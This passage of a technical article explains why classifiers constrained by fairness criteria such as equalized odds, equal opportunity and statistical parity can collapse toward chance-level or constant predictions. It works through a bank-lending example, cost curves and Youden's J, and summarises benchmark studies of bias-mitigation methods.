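In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) define trivial accuracy as the highest accuracy a rule can reach without using its input. Always predicting the more common outcome reaches it, so it equals that outcome's share. They consider it a very low standard that any properly trained classifier should exceed. At the bank, trivial accuracy is 72.5%, and only C exceeds it.

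The bank should still keep B, because accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. At the bank's payoffs, a false positive wastes the 1 unit it costs to examine a file, while a false negative loses 3 units, the applicant's value of 4 minus the 1 unit for the examination. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, find it hard to imagine any application in which the two mistakes matter equally.

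Unlike J, accuracy also gives credit for guessing. Powers compares J to marking four-option exam questions with 3 points for a right answer and minus 1 for a wrong one, so that a guesser scores zero on average.

Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, offer a way to reconcile accuracy with value. They ask for which costs and base rates a classifier beats both constants, and call these its operating range. To find it, combine the costs and the base rate into one number:

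s = ((1 − b) × cost of a false positive) / (b × cost of a false negative)

In the ROC plane, lines of slope s connect classifiers with equal expected cost. A classifier beats "reject all" if TPR / FPR exceeds s and beats "accept all" if (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) is less than s. These ratios are the two likelihood ratios, so B's operating range runs from s = 0.43 to s = 2.33.

Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, and by that measure B beats both constants for base rates between 30% and 70%. The bank's overall base rate is 27.5%, just below this range, so B is less accurate than "reject all". At the bank's actual payoffs, the range is 12.5% to 43.75%, and 27.5% is well inside it.

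For a classifier on the chance line, such as A, both ends of the range of s are 1. A is therefore never better than both constant classifiers, whatever the costs and base rates, and all three tie only at s = 1. For any classifier above the line, the range includes s = 1 and some values on both sides of it. So J is positive exactly when, for some costs and base rates, the classifier is better than giving everyone the same answer.

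An informative classifier may not be useful in the bank's circumstances. Young workers have a base rate of 10%, which is below the range where B is useful at these payoffs. B finds 140 good applicants among them, worth 560 units, but the bank has to examine 680 files at a cost of one unit each, so it loses 120 units. With C it loses 40. Both classifiers are informative about young workers, but the bank would be better off ignoring their applications, because a positive mark pays for itself only if it is right at least 25% of the time. For young workers, B's positive marks are right 21% of the time and C's 23%.

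An informative classifier can thus be useless to a particular organisation. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, show that this happens to every classifier that makes mistakes once one outcome becomes rare enough. They suggest measuring a classifier by the share of the better constant classifier's misclassification cost that it removes. Reducing an error rate from 1% to 0.4% removes 60%, which they consider respectable. If we count only errors, C makes 31% fewer than rejecting everyone would, and B makes 9% more. If we count the bank's payoffs, both do much better than accepting everyone. A is worse than the better constant classifier on both measures.

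### Hard cases

A constant classifier can be the right policy. If the bank has enough staff, examining every file earns 800 units. But the bank can work this out from the base rate and the payoffs before it has a classifier, so the 800 units are not evidence of predictive value.

Marking every applicant born on the first nine days of a month predicts no better than marking them by reference number, even though a birthday is a real fact about the applicant. A complicated model trained on hundreds of irrelevant features would do no better. The bank could discover this only by comparing the marks with the applicants' actual outcomes.

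A classifier close to the chance line can still have predictive value if it uses a good score with an extreme threshold. Suppose the bank sets the threshold so high that it marks only 2% of the experienced workers who repay and 0.1% of those who don't. J is only 0.019, yet the likelihood ratio of a positive mark is 20, and 40 of the 44 people marked repay. A positive mark is excellent evidence of repayment, but so few people receive one that the bank earns only 116 units, compared with 2,000 for examining every experienced worker's file. J measures how well a rule separates all the repayers from all the non-repayers, so it can be tiny even when a positive mark is reliable. Lowering the threshold would make this rule useful, whereas no threshold helps if the score is unrelated to repayment.

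An extreme threshold also makes the fairness gaps small. If the same rule marked as positive 1% of the young workers who repay and 2% of the experienced workers who repay, the gap in TPR would be only 0.01, though the experienced workers would be twice as likely to be marked positive.

In an extreme version of the earlier example where city and countryside applicants cancelled each other out, the rule is always right about applicants from cities and always wrong about those from the countryside. If half the repayers and half the non-repayers in each group live in cities, TPR and FPR are both 0.5, and a loan officer who sees only the mark and the age group learns no more from the mark than from a coin toss. But an officer who also knows the address can reverse the rural marks and be right every time. Among experienced workers, the mark and the address each provide 0 bits alone, but together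 they provide all 0.92. Benish describes a milder case with two medical tests that provide 0.28 and 0.08 bits separately but 0.42 together.

Whether a mark has predictive value therefore depends on what else the user knows. The choice between this rule and a lottery also matters to applicants, because a lottery with a probability of 0.5 gives a rural repayer an even chance of acceptance, while this rule always rejects them.

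With a separate lottery for each group, the mark carries information only about which group someone belongs to. Suppose the bank draws experienced workers with a probability of 0.5 and young workers with a probability of 0.1. On average it marks 3,200 people, of whom 1,020 repay. Those marked include 46% of all repayers and 38% of all non-repayers, so J is 0.09 for the applicants as a whole, even though it is zero within each group. In the extreme case, the bank would examine every experienced worker's file and no young worker's, as it could with the base-rate score. It would earn 2,000 units, two and a half times as much as by examining everyone. We have to calculate J within each group to find out whether a classifier adds to what the bank already knows from the base rates.

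A classifier below the line carries information, but it costs the bank money until someone reverses its labels. Suppose a programmer swaps B's labels, so the bank examines exactly the files that B would have rejected. TPR is now 0.3 and FPR is 0.7. The staff examine 4,720 files to find 660 good applicants, the same number that A finds in 2,400 files, and the bank loses 2,080 units. Reversing the labels again restores B, whereas reversing A's labels only produces another lottery, with a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.3.

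### How sampling error blurs the line

Because a lottery's rates vary from draw to draw, its measured J will almost never be exactly zero. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference between the measured and the true value, is approximately:

√( TPR × (1 − TPR) / number of positives + FPR × (1 − FPR) / number of negatives )

For a lottery with a probability of 0.3, this is 0.013 among experienced workers and 0.034 among young ones. In about 95% of tests on 2,000 young workers, the lottery's J would be between −0.07 and 0.07.

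Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 young workers who repaid. Tripling the number of non-repayers would reduce the standard error only from 0.034 to 0.033. To halve the original error, the bank would need about 800 repayers, or 8,000 applications from young workers if the base rate stayed at 10%. The total size of a test set can therefore be misleading, since the bank has 8,000 applications but its estimate of J for young workers depends mainly on 200 of them.

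B is easy to distinguish from a lottery because its J of 0.4 is more than ten standard errors above zero. A weak classifier is harder to distinguish. If its true J among young workers were 0.05, its measured J would fall within the normal range for a lottery about two times out of three. A measured J of 0.04 is compatible with a true J anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.11, so the bank could not tell whether the classifier was slightly better than a lottery, no better, or slightly worse.

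A rule with no predictive value can also appear to have some by chance. If the bank tried twenty unrelated birthday rules on the young workers and kept the best one, that rule would typically have a measured J of about 0.06. On a new sample of young workers, its expected J would be zero.

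## How enforcing equalized odds can push a useful classifier to the chance line

An organisation that wants equalized odds will normally start with a useful classifier and try to correct it. The corrected classifier can still end up on or near the chance line. This can happen even when base rates are equal, so the conflict with statistical parity need not be the cause. Poor predictions for one group are enough, as is a correction that discards information the organisation already has.

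### Changing the marks by group

Post-processing leaves a trained classifier alone and changes its outputs afterwards. The standard method for equalized odds comes from Hardt and colleagues. The corrected decision can depend only on the original mark, the person's group and a random draw. For each group the organisation chooses two probabilities: p, the chance of acceptance for people with a positive mark, and q, the chance for everyone else. The group's new rates are then:

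new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

With p = 1 and q = 0 the classifier is unchanged, and with p = 0 and q = 1 the correction reverses every mark. When p equals q, everyone in the group has the same chance of a positive decision, whatever their mark. The possible combinations of p and q fill a parallelogram in the ROC plane whose corners are the original classifier, the reversed one and the two constant classifiers.

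Equalized odds requires the groups to share a point, which must lie where their parallelograms overlap. The organisation chooses the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss from mistakes. This loss and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities (two per group), so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) describes a later method that also computes its corrections with a linear program. Hardt and colleagues' method needs no retraining and no access to the features, only the counts of true and false positives and negatives in each group.

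Both constant classifiers are corners of every parallelogram, and the chance line connects them. Every group can therefore reach the whole line, and the linear program always has a solution. How much better than chance it can be depends on J. If we subtract the new FPR from the new TPR, we get:

new J = (p − q) × J

Since p − q lies between −1 and 1, no choice of probabilities moves J further from zero. The corrected classifier therefore cannot be more informative than the original was for the worst-predicted group. Tang and Zhang (2022) point out in *Attainability and Optimality* that it is often less informative than that.

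### A worked case

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and half of each group is actually positive. The classifier is at (0.1, 0.9) for group 1 and at (0.4, 0.6) for group 2. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the best point the groups can share is group 2's current point. To move group 1 there, the organisation accepts 62.5% of the group 1 members the classifier marked positive and 37.5% of the rest.

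| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 2 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 300 | 300 |
| False positives | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| J | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

After the correction, the classifier makes four times as many mistakes in group 1, and no decision in group 2 changes. Philosophers call this levelling down. Statistical parity does not explain the change, because the classifier selected half of each group both before and after the correction.

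Letting the groups' TPRs and FPRs differ by up to 0.05 recovers only 5 of the 30 percentage points of accuracy that group 1 lost. Group 1 can then have an FPR of 0.35 and a TPR of 0.65, which gives it an accuracy of 65%.

Now suppose the classifier is no better than a coin toss for group 2, at (0.5, 0.5). Reversing its predictions gives the same point, so group 2's parallelogram shrinks to the chance line. The two groups' parallelograms then overlap only on that line, where predictions are no better than chance. Equalized odds therefore requires chance-level predictions for group 1 too, even though the classifier was right 90% of the time for that group.

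Enforcing equalized odds can also reduce accuracy for both groups. Suppose the classifier is at (0.1, 0.5) for one group and (0.5, 0.9) for the other. J is 0.4 in both, but neither point is achievable for the other group. The best point achievable for both is about (0.36, 0.64), where J is 0.29. To reach it, the organisation must randomly accept 29% of the people predicted negative in the first group and randomly reject 29% of those predicted positive in the second. With base rates of one half, accuracy falls from 70% to 64% in each group, even though the classifier was originally equally informative about both.

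Equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs, reduces accuracy much less in the original case. The best correction leaves group 1 at (0.1, 0.9) and raises group 2's TPR to 0.9 by accepting everyone with a positive mark and 75% of the others. Group 2's FPR rises to 0.85 and its accuracy drops to 52.5%. Average accuracy over both groups is then 71%, compared with 75% before any correction and 60% under equalized odds. Group 2, which the classifier predicts badly, is now treated more leniently, and the organisation bears the additional false positives.

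### Changing the thresholds of a score

An organisation that still has the scores behind the marks can also move each group's threshold. In the case where both groups lost, if the two points lie on the same ROC curve, the organisation could move the second group's threshold until that group was also at (0.1, 0.5). Both groups would keep a J of 0.4, and no decisions would be randomised.

However, ROC curves usually differ between groups, and an organisation that uses a fixed threshold for each group, with no random draws, can then satisfy equalized odds only where the curves meet. Hardt and colleagues note that they might meet only at the two ends, which are the constant classifiers that accept everyone or reject everyone.

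One way to equalize odds is to use two thresholds per group. People above the higher one qualify, people below the lower one do not, and people in between qualify with a fixed probability. This lets a group reach any point between its curve and the chance line. All groups must share the same point, so at each FPR the group with the lowest curve limits the TPR for everyone. If one group's score is unrelated to the outcome, its curve is the chance line, and every group's classifier can do no better than random selection.

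### What equalized odds cost in a study of credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, so the results are not a guide to lending today. The scores ran from 300 to 850, and the groups were Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The study assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default, which means that a loan to a defaulter costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as turning away someone who would have paid.

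The lender makes the most money by setting a separate threshold for each racial group. The table gives the profit under four other rules as a share of that maximum.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender almost three times as much as equal opportunity. The score was most accurate for white borrowers, and equal opportunity lets the lender use that extra accuracy to turn away more white defaulters. Equalized odds forbids this, because white defaulters would then be less likely to get a loan than defaulters from other groups. In the paper's words, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". Equalized odds also made the lender more cautious, so people in every group who would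 have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

The corrected rule was still far better than a constant one, since rejecting everybody would have earned nothing. The scores were informative for all four groups, so the lowest curve was well above the chance line.

Hardt and colleagues regard the loss in performance as a benefit of the criterion because it falls on the lender, which can collect better data or find features that work for every group. Under a rule that only maximises profit, a small group may not be worth the effort of predicting well, and its members bear the consequences. Equalized odds gives the lender a strong incentive to improve its predictions even for a small group, because one badly predicted group limits performance for all the others. Hardt and colleagues advise investing in better data and features first, and post-processing only when that is no longer possible.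 They also warn that the corrected classifier is not necessarily good in an absolute sense.

This argument works best for a lender, which loses money on every mistake and can often buy more data. It is weaker where decision-makers are barely affected by mistakes, or where nobody knows how to predict better for the worst-served group. Until predictions improve, the correction harms the people being classified as well as the organisation. In the worked case, about 169 members of group 1 who were rightly accepted before the correction are rejected after it, while only about 19 who were wrongly rejected are now accepted.

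### When the correction misses a fair and accurate classifier

A correction can also push a classifier to the chance line when a much better fair classifier exists. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a classifier sees two yes-or-no facts about each person, their group and one other feature. Half of all people have a positive outcome. When the paper's parameter ε is 0.05, group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people and the feature matches it for 90%. Among people with the same outcome, the feature is unrelated to the group.

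The most accurate classifier ignores the feature and predicts from the group alone, with 95% accuracy. It predicts positive for everyone in one group and negative for everyone in the other, which puts the groups at opposite ends of the chance line. Youden's J is therefore zero within each group. Post-processing uses only the prediction and the group, which carry the same information here, so it can only assign predictions at random within each group. Enforcing equalized odds this way reduces accuracy from 95% to 50%.

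Yet a classifier that used only the feature would be right 90% of the time. It would have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups, so it would satisfy equalized odds with a J of 0.8. The correction can't produce this classifier because the original classifier's marks contain no information about the feature.

A score would have preserved that information. The table gives the probability that a person is positive.

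| | Feature present | Feature absent |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive group | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Mostly negative group | 32.1% | 0.6% |

With a single threshold of 50%, the marks match the group. With a threshold of 80% for the mostly positive group and 20% for the other, they match the feature instead, and the organisation gets the fair classifier that is right 90% of the time. Hardt and colleagues had proved that, in general, if the score is close to the true probability, the corrected classifier is close to the best one that satisfies equalized odds.

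Woodworth and colleagues reply that nobody can learn the true probabilities exactly from limited data, and that a restricted model may drop the useful feature even when it produces a score. In their second example, a linear model can use only very few features. The trained model uses group membership, which predicts slightly better, and leaves out the other feature. The correction then gives everyone the same score, with an average squared error of 0.25. A fair model of the same kind could have had an error of at most 0.09.

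A theorem in Tang and Zhang's paper states that post-processing can turn any non-trivial classifier into a non-trivial one with equalized odds. The example also shows that this theorem requires a classifier that is informative within each group separately. A classifier that copies group membership is right 95% of the time, so it is not trivial overall, but its predictions give no information about outcomes within either group.

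### When the most accurate fair classifier is a constant

So far the trouble came from a badly predicted group or from a correction that could not see the features. Pinzón and colleagues show that even with full knowledge of the data, and with only equal opportunity as the requirement, the most accurate solution can be a constant. In their example, four kinds of people differ by group and by one feature. Here it is with 800 people:

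| Group | Feature | People | Actually positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | 300 | 135 | 45% |
| 1 | present | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 2 | absent | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 2 | present | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Accepting everybody classifies 520 people correctly, or 65%. The most accurate classifier rejects only the 300 people in the first row, since fewer than half of them are positive, and classifies 550 people correctly, or 68.75%. But it accepts all the positives in group 2 and only 75 of the 210 in group 1, so it violates equal opportunity.

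To keep TPRs equal while rejecting people from the first row, the organisation would also have to reject positives in group 2. Rejecting people from the first row raises overall accuracy by about 0.06 points for each percentage point it takes off group 1's TPR. Lowering group 2's TPR by a point reduces overall accuracy by at least 0.26 points, because at least three quarters of the people rejected from that group are positive. The loss always exceeds the gain, so no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity, or the stricter equalized odds, can be more than 65% accurate.

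Earlier results of this kind also required differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's data noticeably affects the trained model, but Pinzón and colleagues did not need it. They also show that the problem cannot arise if each group contains some people who are more likely than not to be positive and some who are less likely. A classifier can then satisfy equal opportunity and still beat the better constant. If that constant is "reject everyone", the organisation can accept a few likely positives from each group, in proportions that keep the TPRs equal, and each acceptance is right more often than wrong. If it is "accept everyone", the organisation can reject a few likely negatives in the same way. The example does not meet this condition because everybody in group 2 is more likely than not to be positive.

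The example depends on maximising accuracy. Consider a rule that accepts all 100 people in the second row, 69% of those in the fourth, and nobody else. Its TPR is 36% in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity, and its J is 0.23 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 2. Only 52% of its decisions are right, so anyone maximising accuracy would choose the constant classifier instead. But if a wrong acceptance counted twice as much as a wrong rejection, this rule would beat both accepting everyone and rejecting everyone. An organisation can therefore end up at a corner of the chance line because it combined a fairness criterion with a poor measure of success, even though fair and informative rules were available.

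### Withholding predictions at random

Some organisations need calibrated scores, but when base rates differ between groups, calibrated scores can satisfy equalized odds only if prediction is perfect. Pleiss and colleagues therefore asked what happens if an organisation keeps calibration and equalizes only one kind of error.

The algorithm replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because the base rate is a calibrated score. The organisation increases the share of scores replaced until the chosen error is equal in both groups.

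At the bank, suppose that calibrated scores average 0.60 among experienced workers who repay and 0.46 among young workers who repay. To make these averages equal, the bank has to lower the first one towards the experienced workers' base rate of 0.333. The share of experienced workers who lose their own score is:

(0.60 − 0.46) / (0.60 − 0.333) = 52.5%

For more than half of the experienced workers, the bank's decision would not depend on what was in the application. The other kind of error would also become less equal between the groups. Calibration sets the average score among people who do not repay at 0.20 for experienced workers and 0.06 for young workers. The correction raises the experienced workers' average to 0.27, so the gap grows from 0.14 to 0.21.

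Sometimes even withholding individual predictions for a whole group is not enough to equalize the average scores. If the average score among young repayers were 0.28, the bank could not match it, because giving every experienced worker the base rate would still leave an average of 0.333. Pleiss and colleagues ran into this problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalize the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. White defendants' scores would have had to be worse than giving each of them the group's base rate.

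The other two experiments went better. On income data, the correction equalized false negatives between men and women, but it widened the gap in false positives and raised the overall error. The heart disease experiment, with 906 adults, compared middle-aged people with seniors and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The two groups' total weighted errors were already nearly equal, so the correction changed little.

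Pleiss and colleagues raise two objections to their own algorithm. It achieves equality only by making predictions worse for one group, and it picks the affected people at random, which is unfair within that group. A different algorithm might spread the burden more evenly, but they prove that none can make fewer errors while meeting the same conditions. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. For COMPAS, they say the most meaningful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants, using more data or better features.

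Other criteria have similar trivial solutions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) studies sufficiency, which extends predictive parity by also requiring negative marks to be right equally often in each group. If the definition allows constant classifiers within a group, a solution always exists, "albeit in a trivial way", because the classifier can mark everyone in one group positive and everyone in the other negative. At the bank, every positive mark would then belong to an experienced worker and every negative one to a young worker, so the criterion would hold because neither kind of mark could be compared across groups.

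### Collapse during training

The alternative to post-processing is to include fairness in training. Tang and Zhang prove that, with the same costs and the same criterion, the best classifier trained this way is at least as good as the best one from post-processing. In their analysis, post-processing amounts to training under extra restrictions, because it must treat people in the same group with the same score alike.

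Many training methods minimise a sum of this form:

error + λ × gap between groups

The weight λ sets how much equality matters. Other methods impose a hard limit on the gap, as *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) does. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a result that, for statistical parity and equal opportunity, a limit on unfairness is equivalent to a penalty with a suitable weight.

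A penalty works very well on Woodworth and colleagues' first example. Training minimizes the error rate plus λ times the gap, which is the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between groups. This total is 0.05 + λ for the classifier that copies group membership, 0.10 for the one that copies the feature, and 0.50 for a constant classifier. For any λ above 0.05, training picks the classifier that copies the feature, which is 90% accurate, whereas post-processing reduced accuracy to 50%.

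But a constant also has a gap of zero, so training will produce one if nothing better is available. In the first worked case, the uncorrected classifier is wrong for 25% of people and has a gap of 0.3, for a total of 0.25 + 0.3λ. If the only alternative were a constant, training would result in the constant once λ exceeded 0.83. Accuracy would drop suddenly, from 75% at a λ of 0.8 to 50% at 0.9.

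A model may have this few options because it makes no random decisions. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example for statistical parity. With 800 people, it looks like this:

| Group | People | Actually positive |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, all with identical features | 400 | 300 |
| Disadvantaged, first type | 200 | 100 |
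| Disadvantaged, second type | 200 | 0 |

A deterministic model must accept all or none of the advantaged group, because its members have identical features. Statistical parity then requires it to do the same for the disadvantaged group. Accepting everyone and accepting no one are each wrong for 400 people. A randomized model can accept a random half of the advantaged group and everyone of the disadvantaged group's first type. It is then wrong for only 300 people, so randomness makes the fair classifier more useful here. Randomness would not help under equalized odds. No rule can predict outcomes within the advantaged group, so both groups would have to be on the chance line.

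Requiring exact equality on a small training sample can also leave only extreme solutions. Suppose, as Woodworth and colleagues do, that one group has two actual positives and the other has three. If the model makes no random decisions, the TPR must be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the two TPRs can be equal only at 0 or 1. If the same is true of the FPRs, the only classifiers left are one that always predicts positive, one that always predicts negative, one that is right on every case in the sample, and one that is wrong on every case.

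This problem can also occur in large samples. With the bank's 2,000 experienced and 200 young repayers, the two groups' TPRs can be equal at many values. With 2,001 experienced repayers, they could be equal only at 0 and 1, because 2,001 and 200 have no common factor greater than 1. Woodworth and colleagues therefore train with a tolerance, then post-process on fresh data to reduce the remaining gap.

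Another family of methods trains the model against an adversary, a second model trained to predict a person's group from the first model's output. If that output is the same for everyone, it gives the adversary no information about the group. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for choosing among several treatments, notes that adversarial training is known to be unstable and may fail to reach the intended level of fairness, so it adds a penalty on the covariance between the model's output and the group. The penalty narrows the gap between the groups' average outputs, but a constant output also has zero covariance with the group. Only the part of the objective that rewards good treatment choices discourages the model from producing a constant output.

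Training can also fail in the opposite direction and leave a model both informative and unfair. The true gap between groups jumps whenever a person crosses the threshold, which makes it hard to minimise, so many methods replace it with something smoother. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) examined several of these substitutes for statistical parity and equal opportunity. A popular one compares the groups' average scores instead of their selection rates. Adding the same amount to everybody's score leaves that comparison unchanged but may push many people from one group over the threshold and few from the other. On 1,000 people from a standard income dataset, the fairness setting had no effect on the true gap for a complex model.

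A developer who raises λ may therefore see no improvement for a long time and keep raising it. At the value that closes the gap, a constant prediction could be what minimizes the penalized loss. Comparisons across many datasets would be needed to show how often real systems reach equality by losing accuracy.

A well-chosen penalty can make collapse less likely. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) compares scores in the worst-served group with those in the rest of the data. Its penalty falls when the model separates that group's positives more clearly from negatives, and that group's negatives more clearly from positives. A classifier that gives everyone the same score separates no positives from negatives, so it does not reduce the penalty. In the worked case, the method would try to move group 2 up towards (0.1, 0.9), which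 post-processing cannot do. Its success depends on whether the images contain enough information about that group.

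## How often parity is reached by losing accuracy

How often methods reach parity by losing accuracy depends on the data and the method. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), an image benchmark, fairness methods made predictions worse for both groups in 39 of 90 combinations of method and dataset. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that on tabular data, such as income or criminal records, most methods instead moved favourable decisions from one group to the other. Since anyone can reach parity by ruining the predictions, it helps to check whether a method can reach it without doing so.

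### Overwriting predictions as a baseline

*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds a baseline by randomly overwriting a trained classifier's predictions. It replaces a random 10% of them with a single label, usually the more common one in the data, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, where the classifier is constant. Plotting accuracy against the fairness gap at each step gives a line from the original classifier to the constant one. A fairness method that falls below this line has lost more accuracy than random overwriting would have lost to reach the same gap.

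If Fairea overwrites a share m of the predictions, then on average, in every group:

new J = (1 − m) × J

new gap = (1 − m) × old gap

The second equation holds for the gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR. Removing 80% of a gap by adding noise also removes 80% of J, so a method that removes 80% of the gap and keeps more than 20% of J does better than adding noise.

Many studies report macro-recall instead of J. Macro-recall is the average of TPR and the share of actual negatives that the classifier marks negative. It equals (1 + J)/2, so J = 2 × macro-recall − 1. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives macro-recall for eight fairness methods on conventional models, including results for COMPAS by race. The "average odds gap" in the table is the mean of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, and the last column applies the two equations above.

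| Method | Average odds gap | J | J if overwriting had closed the gap as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.257 | 0.28 | |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.030 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Reject option | 0.048 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Correlation tuning | 0.054 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial training | 0.134 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Post-processing for equalized odds cost about a third of J, which is a real loss but nowhere near the chance line. The reject option, which changes only the decisions close to the threshold, removed four fifths of the gap for nothing. So did correlation tuning, which weakens the link between group and outcome in the training data. (The figures average four types of model and three random splits of the data, so the last column is approximate.)

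The same methods did less well elsewhere. Adversarial training widened the COMPAS gap by sex from 0.259 to 0.329. On income data, the reject option cut the gap in selection rates between men and women from 0.181 to 0.036 but raised the average odds gap from 0.086 to 0.118. This trade-off is expected from an informative classifier when base rates differ.

The older and broader comparisons show worse results. Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods in 2021 and found that 15% of cases fell below the baseline. In another 34%, accuracy fell and the gap between groups grew.

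*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was a larger follow-up. It tested 17 methods, counting variants, on eight tasks with seven types of model, and repeated each run 50 times. Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of cases. The share of cases that narrowed the gap but fell below the baseline varied by task, and on income data it was 15% for sex and 8% for race.

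Results varied widely between methods. Reweighing, which only changes how much each training example counts, beat the baseline or improved both measures in 77% of cases. One version of calibrated equalized odds, which withholds predictions at random from the better-predicted group, did so in 13% and made both measures worse in 68%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the second method, because it equalizes a weighted error rate and the study judged it by selection rates, TPR and FPR.

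Learned fair representations, which try to hide the group in the data before training, are the clearest example of how a method can rank high on parity while losing accuracy. They improved fairness in 71% of scenarios and reduced performance by a large amount in 89%, both the highest shares of any method. Among the 17 methods, they ranked near the top for equal selection rates and equal odds, and near the bottom for macro-recall and for equal error rates between groups. A nearly constant classifier would produce this pattern. For example, a classifier that always predicts a low income misclassifies 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the income data, so its overall error rates stay unequal. For the same reason, overwriting does not close this gap, and the study has no baseline for equal error rates.

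### What a place below the baseline means

How demanding the baseline is depends on how common the majority label is. At the bank, classifier B is 70% accurate, while rejecting everyone is 72.5% accurate. Replacing half of B's decisions with rejections would raise its accuracy to 71.25% and halve its gap in selection rates. This would count as an improvement on both measures under Fairea, but J would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

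One of the datasets that Chen and colleagues used in 2022 covers whether a bank's clients will take out a deposit, and 87.3% of its cases have the same label. A constant classifier that always predicts this label is 87.3% accurate, so an informative method can easily fall below the line. The researchers found the worst trade-offs on this dataset, possibly in part because a constant classifier loses so little accuracy there. They also used macro-recall and three other performance measures alongside accuracy, which reduces the problem.

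The 15% in the 2021 study is the share of methods that narrowed the gap but lost more accuracy than adding noise would have for the same reduction, not the share that ended up on the chance line. A classifier above the line may still not be good enough to use. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* therefore adds a second line at 90% of performance, because a fairer model that misses serious illness is hard to accept.

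### Setting thresholds on the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared fairness methods with each other instead of with noise. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to post-processing. Researchers usually required exact equality from post-processing but only approximate equality from other methods, and those methods often started from a different underlying model.

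For the first problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained for fairness and resets its group thresholds to the most accurate ones, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are and lets researchers compare two models on equal terms.

They trained 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios, using six datasets with up to 2.3 million rows. The main tasks were to predict income, commuting time, health insurance, moving house and employment from an American census survey, with four racial groups. In every scenario, setting a separate threshold for each group on the most accurate model was at least as accurate as every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error. Learned fair representations again reached small gaps but lost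 a lot of accuracy.

The other methods still had some use. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method, which had happened to produce better scores.

Even the method that loses the least accuracy may lose a lot if one group's score is uninformative. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that theory allows cases where post-processing fails badly, like the one in which the trained classifier copied group membership. They suggest that such cases did not arise in their experiments because modern models for tabular data produce scores close to the true probabilities. They did not test images or text. Group-specific thresholds also require the organisation to know each person's group when it makes the decision, which may be impossible or illegal.

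Post-processing was among the three methods that most often reduced performance in the 2022 study, but the version tested there differed from Cruz and Hardt's, which explains the different results. The 2022 version randomly changed a finished classifier's labels to equalize the odds. Cruz and Hardt moved the thresholds of a score and allowed a tolerance. In one of their examples, a tolerance of 0.05 was enough to avoid random decisions entirely.

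Adjusting thresholds can still reduce accuracy substantially. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examined subgroups defined by several characteristics at once. Optimizing thresholds for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off subgroup. A different subgroup is often worst off after a correction, so the worst-off figure alone doesn't show how any particular subgroup's accuracy changed. The study therefore also compared each subgroup's accuracy before and after the correction, and found that all of them had lost a similar amount.

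### Who loses when a gap closes in image data

Tan and colleagues' benchmark is the most direct recent test of who gains and who loses. It covers 13 methods on seven image datasets, including faces and skin lesions. For each dataset, the researchers first tuned an ordinary model carefully, choosing the one that came closest to the best result seen for each group. They then looked for the version of each fairness method that did the least harm, taking one that helped both groups if any existed. Adding up their results on the test data gives:

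| Change compared with the ordinary model | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 | 32% |
| Worse-off group did better, better-off group did worse | 9 | 10% |
| Both groups did worse | 39 | 43% |
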